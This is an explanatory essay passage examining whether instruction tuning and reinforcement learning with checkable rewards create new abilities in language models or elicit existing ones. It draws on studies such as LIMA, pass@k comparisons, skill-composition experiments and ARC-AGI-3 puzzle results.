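A model can encounter a task in web text during pretraining even if the task is absent from the tuning set. Both studies included the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ordinary text contains many arguments of that form. The experiments show that tuned models can follow instructions for tasks outside the tuning set, but not that they can do tasks new to both pretraining and tuning.

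### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards departs further from predicting existing text. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant form of later training for models that reason at length. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the basic procedure:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
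3. An update to the weights makes the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less so.

In a common version, the update depends on how each reward compares with the average. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 5 + 6 in base 9, writing 12 once and 11 three times. The correct answer is 12, so one attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, for an average of 0.25. The correct attempt's reward is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong attempt's is 0.25 below it. If all four attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

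A next-token predictor has the lowest loss when its probabilities match what people write, mistakes included. If 30% of comparable pages carry at ten by mistake and write 11, the best predictor gives "11" a probability of 30%. Reinforcement learning instead pushes that probability towards zero. It also checks the final answer, so the model can reach it by steps that no person has written.

But the model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reinforce. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a set of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that this lack of rewards is particularly severe in domains that are new to the model. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to build on what the base model can already do, at least at first.

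### A thousand examples or fewer

Researchers disagree about whether later training creates abilities or draws out those the base model already has. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for the second view. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. They tuned a base model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model. It could also hold a coherent conversation, although the 1,000 examples contained no dialogues.

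A thousand examples can't contain much of what such a model knows about history or cooking, but people's preferences may reward style more than correctness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight base model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% of new problems right, and the mathematics-tuned model got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 mathematics examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

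These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. They are weaker evidence that tuning created the ability to reason, because tuning may only have made the model more reliable at a method it already used occasionally.

Hewitt's team showed that a model can learn to follow instructions without training on any. They tuned Llama-2-7B on the answers from the LIMA set and left out the instructions. An automatic judge preferred this model to an ordinary instruction-tuned one in 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained by essentially the same method could use instructions effectively.

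Training on answers alone can't teach which answer belongs to which instruction, so the base model must have learned much of that connection already. Hewitt and colleagues found that, given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the real answer than to another instruction's answer in 80.4% of cases, about as often as the tuned model (77.4%). The base model presumably failed to produce such answers because it assigned even higher probabilities to other kinds of text, such as another instruction.

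Some seemingly unsuitable training data still worked to some extent. A model tuned only on writing poems from their titles could follow instructions for other kinds of text, and won about 23% of comparisons. Training on chess games didn't help Llama-2-7B. The researchers then left the base model's weights unchanged and combined its predictions with three handwritten rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 tokens. This combination won 24.4% of comparisons, although the rules weren't specific to recipes, biographies or any other task.

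This is strong evidence that basic instruction following is easy to elicit from base models. The judge compared general chat answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficult mathematics or programming. Hewitt's team note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, so a "base model" may already have been trained on some. They repeated the main experiment on OLMo, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any, and got almost the same result.

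Lu and colleagues made the broader claim in 2023 that the abilities of instruction-tuned models reduce to in-context learning. On this view, tuning lets a model given only an instruction use the same ability that a base model uses when given examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a related experiment on adapting models to a new language. Abruptly switching the training language could almost destroy in-context learning within 2,000 steps, and this loss, rather than a failure to learn the language, prevented later abilities from appearing. The experiment suggests that in-context learning is necessary for those abilities, but doesn't show that it is sufficient. Even if the reduction is correct, it leaves open whether in-context learning itself is recall, inference, composition or the fitting of new rules.

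### Success in one of many attempts

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers often use the scoring rule from the vintage models' programming test, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. This measure is called pass@k. If each attempt is independent and has a probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt it measures reliability. With many, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

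Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model solves 60 of them with a probability of 0.3 per attempt, another 20 with a probability of 0.02, and the rest never. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 60 with a probability of 0.9 and no others. The expected scores are

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

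Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves of this shape in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its tuned version. In a separate training run, accuracy at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but reduces how many it can find.

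A large k can make a base model look more capable than it is in several ways, one of which is giving it more chances to guess correctly. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly. On harder competition problems, it had a valid solution for five of six. The programming results are also difficult to explain by luck, since a program has to pass a series of tests. Guessing therefore doesn't account for the main result, though the researchers could check only a small share of the solutions by hand.

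Another objection is that a model which is right once in 256 attempts is of little practical use without a way to check its work, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to trust.

Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability, because errors build up over many steps. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about one in five billion to 37%, so the model can finish tasks that its base model would not finish in any realistic number of attempts. Whether training drew out this ability or created it depends on whether we count the single step or the whole task as the ability.

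Yue and colleagues' claim is limited to models that learn only from their own attempts, so the dispute doesn't cover all later training. They also tested a model tuned on solutions written by a stronger model, and it beat its base model at both small and large k. They accept that this kind of training adds reasoning patterns.

### Reports of gains beyond the base model

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply that uses the same measure. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, provides teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Base models from three families scored higher with both 1 attempt and 256 attempts. But the teacher supplied the new reasoning patterns, so the result may be closer to learning from a stronger model than to discovery.

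Other replies test whether training teaches a model to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 7, 5 and 2 can make 31 as (3 × 7) + (5 × 2), or 30 as 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)). After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training, and could use arrangements of operations they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced arrangements, like the one for 31, before deep ones, and remained weak when the nested part was on the right, as in the one for 30. To write that expression, a model has to commit to the 3 before working out what to multiply it by. This may be the same difficulty as in the path-star puzzle, where the hardest decision comes first.

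*Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On test problems that chained three together, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. A 30-billion-weight model scored 78%, compared with 58%. The trained skill therefore extended to longer chains than the pairs used in training. But these figures are averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the base models would have solved the same problems within 256 attempts.

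However, training a model on separate skills does not always teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills became good at each but usually failed at problems that combined them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

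*Select and Improve* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. It tested models on chains of algebra problems that they could already solve individually. Reinforcement learning substantially improved their performance on chains of three to five parts if they had first practised two-part chains, but produced no improvement if they had practised no chains. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that models could learn to combine known skills through reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' models may already have been able to combine skills a little. A model has to link two steps at least occasionally to get any rewards to learn from.

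I don't expect a single answer to hold for all forms of reinforcement learning. The evidence so far suggests that this training can extend an existing skill well past what the base model does in practice, but seldom produces a skill the base model lacks entirely.

### Unfamiliar games

Current systems have had much more training after pretraining than the models in most of these experiments, and they do far better on new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a series of moves. They don't rely on language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that models can't memorise them.

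When the test was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to a revised version of the paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With another harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

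These scores are hard to explain as recall of stored solutions. Astra kept notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This looks much more like fitting rules to observations than copying a similar example. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

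The games are also less novel than they were in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the test games themselves. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

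The software around a model also affects how well it performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game on the official harness, but that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% therefore reflects later training, written reasoning and a way to keep notes, as well as whatever the base models learned from predicting the next token. Testing the base models on the same games would help separate these effects. A score of zero would be hard to interpret, though, because a base model might fail just by not writing a legal move. Researchers could reduce that problem by showing it some turns from a different game first and allowing it many attempts.
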